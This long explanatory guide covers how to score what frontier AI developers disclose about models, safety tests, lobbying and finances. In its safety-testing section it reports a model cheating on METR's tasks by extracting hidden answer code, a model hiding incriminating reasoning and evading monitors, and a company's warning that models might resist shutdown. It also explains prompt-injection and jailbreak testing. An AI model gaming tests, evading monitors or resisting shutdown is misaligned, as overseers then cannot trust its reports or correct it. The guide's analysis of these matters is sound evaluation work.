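# What frontier AI developers disclose about models, safety tests, politics and money, and how to score it

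## What disclosure is, and who has to disclose what

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Outsiders learn about them largely from documents that the companies produce for different reasons and publish or file in different places. A developer usually publishes a system card (also called a model card) with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company does when a model reaches them. Lobbying reports go to the US Congress, election spending reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and listed companies' accounts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. These documents differ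 in who reads them, who checks them and the consequences for the company of a false statement.

A disclosure is a statement of fact that a company makes available to a definite audience. A slogan about "responsible AI" is not a disclosure because it states no fact that anyone could check. A leaked memo may be full of facts, but it is not a disclosure because the company did not make it available. A safety framework counts because it states the company's policy, whether or not staff follow that policy.

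### Openness and good conduct are different things

Openness means releasing the model itself, usually its weights, the learned numbers that others can download and run. The evidence is mixed on whether open developers are more transparent, as people often assume. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company discloses a particular fact. Releasing the weights earned one point out of 100. Two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while three far more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Writer, a business-software company that kept its weights closed, finished in the top three and was one of only two companies to disclose what its flagship model cost to build. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases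 came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Conduct is harder to separate from disclosure, because outsiders mostly see conduct through what the company tells them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 on. A company got a point for each part of a promise if the researchers found the company's own public documentation that it had kept that part, and a zero if they did not. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, but this does not show that they left their weights unguarded. As the researchers acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting, and a company may have good security reasons to keep quiet about its defences. A scorer can also make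 the opposite mistake and mark a company down for worrying behaviour that it disclosed. Anthropic warned investors that its models might "resist shutdown", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). That warning deserves credit as disclosure, however worrying the behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure improves conduct. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate filings, cites two examples. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how large companies respond to AI risks, adds climate reporting, which went from patchy voluntary statements to a common framework and then to legal mandates, after which companies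 changed their behaviour. These cases are encouraging but only loosely comparable to frontier AI, because they involve things that can be counted (injuries, errors, tonnes of carbon), while much of what matters about a frontier model has no agreed unit yet.

### Four audiences

Companies write system cards and safety frameworks for the public. Lobbying and election registers are also for the public, but companies must report to them.

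Other facts go only to regulators. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. Developers' technical documentation also goes to officials. The absence of a public incident report is therefore very weak evidence that no incident took place.

Securities filings are written for investors. In the US they are public, recur on a schedule, and can expose a company to legal liability for material misstatements and misleading half-truths. Their weakness is the test for what goes in, which is whether information is "material", meaning important to an investor. The SEC relies on this general test and has declined to write rules specific to AI. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but a risk to shareholders need not be a risk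 to the people on whom a company uses AI. Defenders of the test reply that harm to others eventually hurts the company through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. This is plausible for harms that someone can trace to a company and sue over, but much less so for diffuse ones.

Private companies give their investors briefings that the public doesn't see. In February 2026, OpenAI told its investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030. The public learned this figure from press reports such as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market* (2026).

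The last audience is the index surveyor, a research group or non-profit that sends companies questions and publishes scores. Surveyors collect existing disclosures and also prompt new ones. When the Transparency Index first asked companies to submit reports, in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Companies can decline to take part. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and received reports from seven; they compiled reports themselves for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of any such score reflects effort spent on the survey. Indexes also differ in what they measure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades safety practice in its AI Safety Index, and it gave no company more than a C+ in July 2026, according to WBUR's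 *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Both indexes produce a composite score, which is one number or grade built from many indicators.

### Compelled, voluntary, or forced out

Compelled disclosure is disclosure that a law requires of the particular company making it. The same document can therefore be compulsory for one developer and voluntary for another. For example, Alphabet must publish quarterly accounts, but anything OpenAI releases about its revenue is voluntary.

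If a company has to report and leaves its filing blank, it either had nothing to report or broke the law, but readers can learn almost nothing from a blank when reporting is voluntary. Voluntary statements also carry no penalty for non-compliance, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a company can make broad promises and keep them only in part, or in ways nobody can verify. It can also stop disclosing, as AI21 Labs did when it published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

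Some facts come out against the company's wishes, through courts, leaks and reporters. In his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit, Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, which no system card had mentioned. Anthropic later settled the suit for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues point out that the prospect of such suits also gives developers a reason to publish less about their training data.

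Reporters supply much of what is known about private companies' finances. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times on 4 December, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, citing unnamed people. The figure is an unaudited run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

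Strictly, a leaked or reported fact becomes a disclosure only when the company confirms it. Wang and colleagues left leaks and press reports out of their scoring, arguing that this lets companies control their own scores and makes the comparison fairer. But it also lets a company keep a damaging fact out of its score by saying nothing. It is better to record such facts separately, because they are evidence about the company but earn it no credit for candour.

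A company can disclose the same financial information in stages, and some of it may leak along the way. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The SEC could then read Anthropic's finances, while everyone else knew only that the draft existed. In October the company gave some figures at an investor event, and Reuters published others. The public S-1 followed on 26 October, 147 days after the draft, and The Straits Times noted that it confirmed a series of the Reuters stories, which were based on leaks. The prospect of a leak can also prompt a company to disclose voluntarily. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own confidential filing in June because it expected the news to leak.

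### Legal form

Much of what a developer discloses about its finances depends on whether it is private or listed, and where it is listed. Companies listed in the US must file public quarterly and annual reports. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had not faced that degree of scrutiny as private firms, according to TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). US companies file their annual reports on Form 10-K, which is standard enough that *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) could compare the AI risks in 10-Ks from more than 7,000 companies.

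| Developer | Legal form on 4 December 2026 | Public accounts at the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Long listed, Nasdaq | Yes |
| Meta | Long listed, Nasdaq | Yes |
| Microsoft | Long listed, Nasdaq | Yes |
| Amazon | Long listed, Nasdaq | Yes |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Listed 12 June 2026, Nasdaq | Yes |
| Anthropic | Listed 19 November 2026, Nasdaq | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft filing | None yet |
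| Mistral | Private, France | None |
| DeepSeek | Private, China | None |
| Alibaba | Listed, Hong Kong and New York | Yes, as a foreign company |
| Z.ai | Listed, Hong Kong | None |

The French and Chinese rows are worth rechecking against the stock exchanges and company registers before relying on them, because a young company's status can change within months.

OpenAI's row is the most likely to change next. On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had moved its expected listing into the first half of 2027. In June OpenAI had said it was in no hurry because it had plans that were "likely easier as a private company". If it does go ahead, SEC procedure will require it to publish its S-1 and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to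 *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters oblige directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This form adds little disclosure, because Delaware law requires such a company to report to its stockholders on that purpose at least every two years but does not require it to publish the report. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI under terms that the company agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page hostile to the company, links to the signed memorandum.

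A stock market listing also gives the public only limited control and limited information. Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to KIOS's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1%, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outside shareholders can read both companies' filings but cannot outvote the people who run them. A parent company's accounts also cover the whole group. SpaceX reports rockets, satellites and xAI in one set of accounts, and gives separate figures for xAI only as far as it chooses or is required to. Of the American companies in the table, only Anthropic files accounts in which selling AI models is the main business.

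### The categories of disclosure

Legal form matters much less for disclosures outside finance. Lobbying disclosure duties depend on whether a company hires lobbyists, and election disclosure duties on whether it spends on campaigns, even if it has never sold shares to the public. The new frontier-AI safety laws, such as California's, apply based on which models a company builds and where it offers them. A private developer may therefore have to file public lobbying reports every quarter without having to publish financial statements.

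The LD-2 is the quarterly report to Congress on lobbying spending and subjects. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates but must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) group is a non-profit that may also engage in politics and generally need not name its donors publicly. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could bias someone who owes a duty to others. One type that is regularly documented is the related-party transaction, a deal between a company and its directors, executives, large shareholders or their relatives.

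| Category | Main document | Audience | Does a law compel it? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | System card | Public | In part | Index surveyors |
| Safety tests | System card, safety framework | Public, regulators | In part | Outside evaluators, if invited |
| Lobbying | LD-2 report | Public | Yes | Congressional offices; sample audits |
| Election spending | FEC reports | Public | Super PACs yes, 501(c)(4) donors mostly no | FEC |
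| Finances | S-1, then 10-K and quarterly reports | Investors, public | If listed or listing | Auditors, SEC |
| Conflicts of interest | Related-party sections of filings | Investors, public | In part, if listed | Company's board, SEC |

The last column covers very different kinds of checking. An auditor tests a company's annual accounts against its books and signs an opinion on them. Congressional staff can see that a lobbying report has arrived and is complete, but that doesn't show that it is true. For safety tests, the closest equivalent to an auditor is an outside evaluator, a separate body that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. The developer usually sets the terms of that work. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators examine their models before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped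 with the tests it reported results for. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a model is capable or was trained on the test questions.

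## Assessing what developers publish about their models

Developers spread what they publish about a model across a system card, sometimes a technical report, documentation for programmers, terms of use, privacy policies and help pages. Anyone assessing this material needs a fixed list of questions, or they will score whatever the company chose to write about. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the most useful ready-made list. A foundation model is a large model on which other products are built. Of the index's 100 indicators, 34 are "upstream" and cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, including usage, monitoring and policies.

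### From question to score

Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence question, notes on what earns the point, and an example answer. Developers score 0 or 1 on each. Wan and colleagues wrote the 2025 indicators early that year, took comments from outside reviewers and the index's advisory board, and approached companies in late April.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six with an extension. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the home page of Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index.

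The team reported on six companies itself because it considered them too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Researchers searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and reports to regulators, and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, for each company, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed material they had found on eight. It did best on downstream facts scattered over many pages and worst on upstream facts, which usually require a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant. An agent is worth using to find policies and product pages, but researchers repeating the exercise would still need to read the system cards themselves.

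Two team members then scored every indicator for every company separately and settled their differences by discussion. All 13 companies, including those that had not written a report, received their draft scores and had a week to respond. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. The team made the final decision on each score. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. The average gain is nearly a quarter of the average final score, so the published totals are not comparable with totals that an outsider compiles from public documents alone.

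Company-written reports averaged 54 points and team-written reports 25. Much of this gap exists because companies put previously unpublished facts in their reports. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. But these companies also scored higher when Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released weights or terms of use, which the team could find without a company's help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these, and the others 3.5. The label "team-written" is loose, because Anthropic and DeepSeek both responded to drafts of their reports.

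### Two indicators, one document

OpenAI's report on o3, its flagship model in May 2025, shows how scoring works. To earn the point for the indicator "Data acquisition methods", a company has to state which of seven methods it uses to acquire the data for building its model: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, data that people create or annotate, data that models generate, or something else.

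OpenAI answered with a passage from the o3 system card that lists information publicly available on the internet, information OpenAI accesses through partnerships with third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this a 0 because the exact methods are unclear. That reading is fair, because "publicly available" information could come from OpenAI's own crawler or from a dataset someone else compiled, a partnership may or may not involve a licence, and the passage doesn't mention data generated by models.

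Scoring the indicator "Compute usage for final training run" takes much less judgement. A company earns the point by disclosing the amount of compute used in the model's final training run, to one significant digit, and explaining how it measured the figure. OpenAI wrote "Not disclosed" and scored 0.

The data question is harder to score consistently. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic describes its web crawler and lists its data sources as public internet information, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data "generated internally". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives this passage a 1. It is more specific than OpenAI's, but the scorers still had to assume that the third-party data was licensed and that the internal data came from models. OpenAI earned a separate point for naming its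 crawler, GPTBot, so its report as a whole did confirm that it crawls the web. A slightly stricter or more lenient scorer could have given both companies the same mark. A one-point difference between two companies therefore means very little until someone has compared the texts.

A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. It can earn the point for energy use by explaining which information it lacks and why, for example because its cloud provider holds the data. It can earn the point for data workers' pay and conditions by stating that it doesn't know them, and the point for licensed data payments by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Anthropic missed the point for licensed data payments because it cited competitive advantage instead. These rules are reasonable for measuring candour, but someone who needs the energy figure has to check whether the report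 contains one.

### The December 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points, which the paper rounds to 40 in some places and 41 in others. The 2024 average was 58. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each, behind Mistral with 18. The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and for Meta (31 and 28), but only the higher ones are consistent with the stated average.

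The five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported safety body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one, which is plausible but untested. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Customers may matter more. The three top scorers overall all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask what it was trained on.

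Scores differ widely between subjects, which the totals don't show. The table gives Wan and colleagues' figures for the share of available points that four frontier developers earned in the subjects most relevant here.

| Subject | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) | xAI (Grok 3) | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 31% |
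| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 26% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Release and distribution | 75% | 88% | 63% | 50% | 69% |
| Usage data | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| Impact | 29% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 29% |

Even the low averages overstate how much most companies disclose. On compute, IBM and Writer earned every point, and the other 11 companies averaged 12%.

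### Checking each subject

**Training data.** Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the size and make-up of their data. They did not disclose how much data they used, in which languages or on which subjects, and they did not give outsiders access to it or enough detail to recreate it. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. The first place to look is the system card, followed by the help page for the company's web crawler and the privacy policy, which should explain whether user conversations are used for training. It helps to record methods, sources and quantities separately, because companies often name their methods but almost never their sources or quantities. It also helps to check for words such as "including". The scorers gave Anthropic no point for writing that its data cleaning methods included "deduplication and classification",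 because that wording leaves room for other methods.

**Compute.** Nine companies disclosed who provided their computing power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used. According to estimates from the research group Epoch, the models that probably used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least. Compute figures for frontier models are therefore usually outside estimates, and anyone quoting one should say so. Google argued in its report that a compute figure, combined with details of architecture and training data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. That concern is more serious for Google than for IBM, whose Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. It is a weaker reason to withhold energy and water use, which reveal much less about how a model works. Ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed nothing about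 the environmental impact of training.

Some partial disclosures are more useful than their score suggests. Meta disclosed the type of chip it used to train Llama 4 and the total processing time, 7.38 million hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a step back from 2024, when Meta gave the number of chips. For estimating compute, though, the total hours are more useful than the number of chips.

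**Capabilities.** Twelve companies published test results for their models, as expected, since good results help sell the product. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat all the tests. OpenAI pointed to two public code repositories, but the scorers found that these did not cover every result it reported. Because the overlap between training data and tests is undisclosed, a benchmark score in a system card is best treated as a claim until an outsider has reproduced it, preferably on questions the developer could not have seen. Readers can also check whether the company describes the model itself. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others earned no points for disclosing basic information such as size and architecture.

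**Distribution.** Disclosure is much better here. Every company publishes terms of use and a log of changes, and nine disclose their main distribution channels. The weak point is version control, where Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no adequate public protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without one, customers can't easily tell whether the model they are using is the one in the system card. The index also covers whether companies disclose quantization, which compresses a model so that it runs more cheaply but may make it perform differently from the one the developer tested.

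**Usage and impact.** No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic did best among the frontier developers because it had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and studies of the economic tasks people use Claude for. These show what people do with the model but not how many people do it. The index's impact section covers the main products that use the model, their monthly users, the largest business and government customers, and any assessment of benefits. OpenAI earned one of the section's seven points. A user count for a product such as ChatGPT doesn't show how many people use a particular model, because several models may run behind one product. IBM and Writer scored very well on usage, but both state that they lack information from customers on how, and how much, they use the models, so some of the two companies' points may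 reflect openness about what they don't know.

### Comparing one year with another

Most of the index's fall from 58 to 40 comes from a change in which companies it included. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the index authors' own summary, presents the fall as a decline in transparency, though it notes that the criteria changed.

By a rough estimate from the published scores, changes in membership explain about two-thirds of the fall. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points, to 49. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had scored above average, and losing them lowered the overall mean by about three points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another eight or nine.

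The remaining five or six points are hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 are reworked versions of old ones and 55 are new. Some became stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Others became easier, for instance by asking about the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies' scores changed far more than the average. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Someone would have to rescore the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules to separate the effect of stricter questions from that of greater secrecy.

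The indicators were the same in 2023 and 2024, but much of the rise from 37 to 58 came from new facts in the companies' first self-written reports.

Comparing one company's answers to the same question from year to year is safer than comparing total scores. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Both companies disclosed less on these questions, regardless of any changes in scoring. Readers still need to check which model each answer describes. Mistral lost its point for open weights because the team scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025. Rankings within a single year are also usable if the reader takes into account who wrote each report.

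All of these scores are now dated. Wan and colleagues assessed the flagship models of May 2025, and o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 have since been superseded. In early December 2026, the index's home page still showed the December 2025 edition as the latest. The indicators are public and much less dated than the scores, so the practical course is to apply the relevant ones to the newest system card, noting the date and the exact passage behind each point.

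### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) to publish a summary of their training content, for which the EU's AI Office provides a template. The duty applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, whatever the model's level of risk. It took effect on 2 August 2025, and Wan and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which penalties apply. The Act as passed gave models already on the market in August 2025 another two years to comply. A missing summary is therefore much more serious for a model released after that date than for o3 or Claude 4, which came out earlier and for which it is not yet evidence of a breach.

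The 2025 index deliberately aligned its data indicators with the categories in the EU template, so the summaries should be easy to combine with the index. It predicted that the summaries would raise scores from 2026 on. There is no new edition to test that prediction, but an assessor can test it directly by scoring a company's published summary on the data indicators and comparing the summary with the claims in the company's system card.

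The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, who can ask for it, and to give certain information to "downstream" firms that build the model into their own products. The public doesn't see either. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign as one way of complying, sets out what the documentation should contain. *MÖVE* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models for the German public sector, mentions model identification, training data and computational resources among its subjects, and turns the Code's requirements into a matrix for scoring models. So a regulator may be able to obtain a figure that a company withholds from everyone else, and the absence of a figure from a system card doesn't show that the company failed to record it. A large customer, such as a government department, can also ask for documentation before it buys.

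The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of this material but doesn't require them to. Seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed it in full by late 2025, and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11 points higher on average than the other five. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code caused the difference, since it came out halfway through their work. Mistral signed in full and still scored 18, so a signature is weak evidence about what a company tells the public.

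### Paperwork and openness

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) criticizes the 2024 edition of the index for depending on what companies choose to report, arguing that transparency depends on what people can find and verify. It proposes an automated system that collects public documents and has several language models score them, without the developer's help. The criticism is only partly right, because Stanford publishes the companies' reports, so any facts disclosed in them become public. But few customers will look there for safety or data disclosures, so an assessor may reasonably note whether a fact also appears in the company's own documentation. Automated scoring can also go wrong, as the false leads from Wan and colleagues' search agent showed.

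EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models, objected more fundamentally that the 2023 edition of the index rewarded paperwork over openness. A developer that releases its weights, code and data lets outsiders investigate questions that its documents don't cover. The 2025 edition gives five points for acceptable-use policies and one for weights. xAI earned six of its 14 points for its policies on acceptable use and model behaviour, and none for its training data or its account of risks. The index also leaves out non-profit and academic developers, who include some of those most likely to release everything, on the grounds that their practices naturally differ from those of companies.

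Stanford HAI defends the index's distinction between openness and transparency, though not in a direct reply to EleutherAI. It argues that being able to download a model's weights doesn't guarantee information about how much compute the developer used, how it assessed risks or what people do with the model. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba support this, since neither earned a point for usage data or impact. But the distinction doesn't justify weighting every indicator equally in a total, because a policy document and a reproducible dataset differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who wants to verify a claim.

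An assessor can avoid much of this problem by scoring verifiability separately. The 2025 list includes indicators on open weights, training code, outside access to the data, data that others could recreate, and tests that others could repeat. IBM was the only company to release its training code, and the only one to give outsiders access to its training data and enough detail to replicate it.

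## Assessing what developers publish about safety tests and incidents

A safety test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, or whether it does so when someone provokes it. Developers report the results in the system card, usually as a percentage or a statement that the model stayed below a threshold. These results are harder to interpret than a figure for compute or training data, because a model's score can vary widely with how hard the testers tried, how many attempts they allowed and what they counted as success. A low score on a dangerous skill may mean the model lacks the skill, or that the testers failed to bring it out.

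### Eight questions about one test

The table below applies eight questions to a test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). The test covers indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other outside material so that an AI agent will follow them instead of its user's request. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted these attacks 99.79% of the time, averaged per query, up from 96.23%.

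| Question | Why it matters | Astra's indirect prompt-injection test |
|---|---|---|
| What risk does the test measure? | A narrow test may stand in for a broad danger | Clear: outside content that redirects an agent |
| Which version of the model, with which safeguards? | The product may differ from the tested model | GPT-6 Astra; no word on safeguards |
| How hard did the testers try? | Weak effort makes a model look safe | Automated attacker, of a kind OpenAI also used in training |
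| How many attempts did they allow? | Rare failures add up | An average per query; no number of attacks or retries |
| Is there a human baseline? | It gives the score a scale | None |
| What was the threshold? | Without one, no result counts as a failure | None |
| Who ran the test? | Developers have an interest in the result | OpenAI; a separate test with Gray Swan, an outside company |
| What did the developer withhold? | Some gaps protect the public, others only the company | The attacks themselves and how many there were |

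The most important weakness is in the third row, the internal prompt-injection test. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red evaluations, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this style of attack. OpenAI was more careful with its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, but it describes no such separation for the prompt-injection test. The Gray Swan test is a better check of whether the improvement extends to other attacks, because Gray Swan has its own attack tools.

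The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again. If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Astra's failure rate of 0.21% then gives an attacker a 19% chance of getting through in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating a trick that never works. Still, 99.79% is less reassuring than it sounds for an agent that reads thousands of web pages. OpenAI handles this better in its multi-turn jailbreak test, where the model passes only if it resists every one of *n* attacks. Astra's failure rate is nevertheless a large improvement, about 18 times lower than the earlier figure. That figure presumably belongs to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the sentence that gives it doesn't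 name the model.

OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the attack texts, which would help attackers, but no similar reason to withhold the number of attacks, which readers need to judge how precise the percentage is.

Much of the card needs the same care. For its main tests of harmful requests, OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. It also ran these tests without the additional safeguards in its products. Comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and OpenAI advises against comparing them with scores in earlier cards. By 29 September OpenAI had logged six edits to the card, one of which corrected health benchmark results from a misconfigured test, so it is worth saving a dated copy of any card before scoring it.

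One finding in a card can also change how to interpret another. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, less visible misbehaviour or both. OpenAI favours the first explanation, citing its other alignment tests, but on 9 September it added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

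### Three results from one evaluation

The testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

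METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
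|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a defensible purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model reached the goal by any means. This is relevant to some dangers, but finding a hidden answer doesn't show that a model could do weeks of real work. Discarding the attempts treats them as neither success nor failure, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

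METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, while the highest would put it far ahead. A report that quotes one figure should give the scoring rule and the interval, and compare the model only with others that METR scored the same way. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

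METR's report also shows that an evaluation isn't necessarily independent just because an outside evaluator is named. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version without the usual safeguards, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An assessor should therefore record whether anyone had the power to block the report, in addition to the evaluator's name.

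### What the laws require

Until 2026 a US developer could choose whether to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January, requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies still write their own thresholds. They must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review.

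New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. The Act covers the same models as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. In California, a system card can serve as this report.

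The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is for developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such a risk for models above a training compute threshold one-tenth of California's.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Presumed over 10^25 |
| Extra duties for large developers | Revenue over $500 million | Same | No revenue test |
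| For the public | Framework, transparency report | Same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
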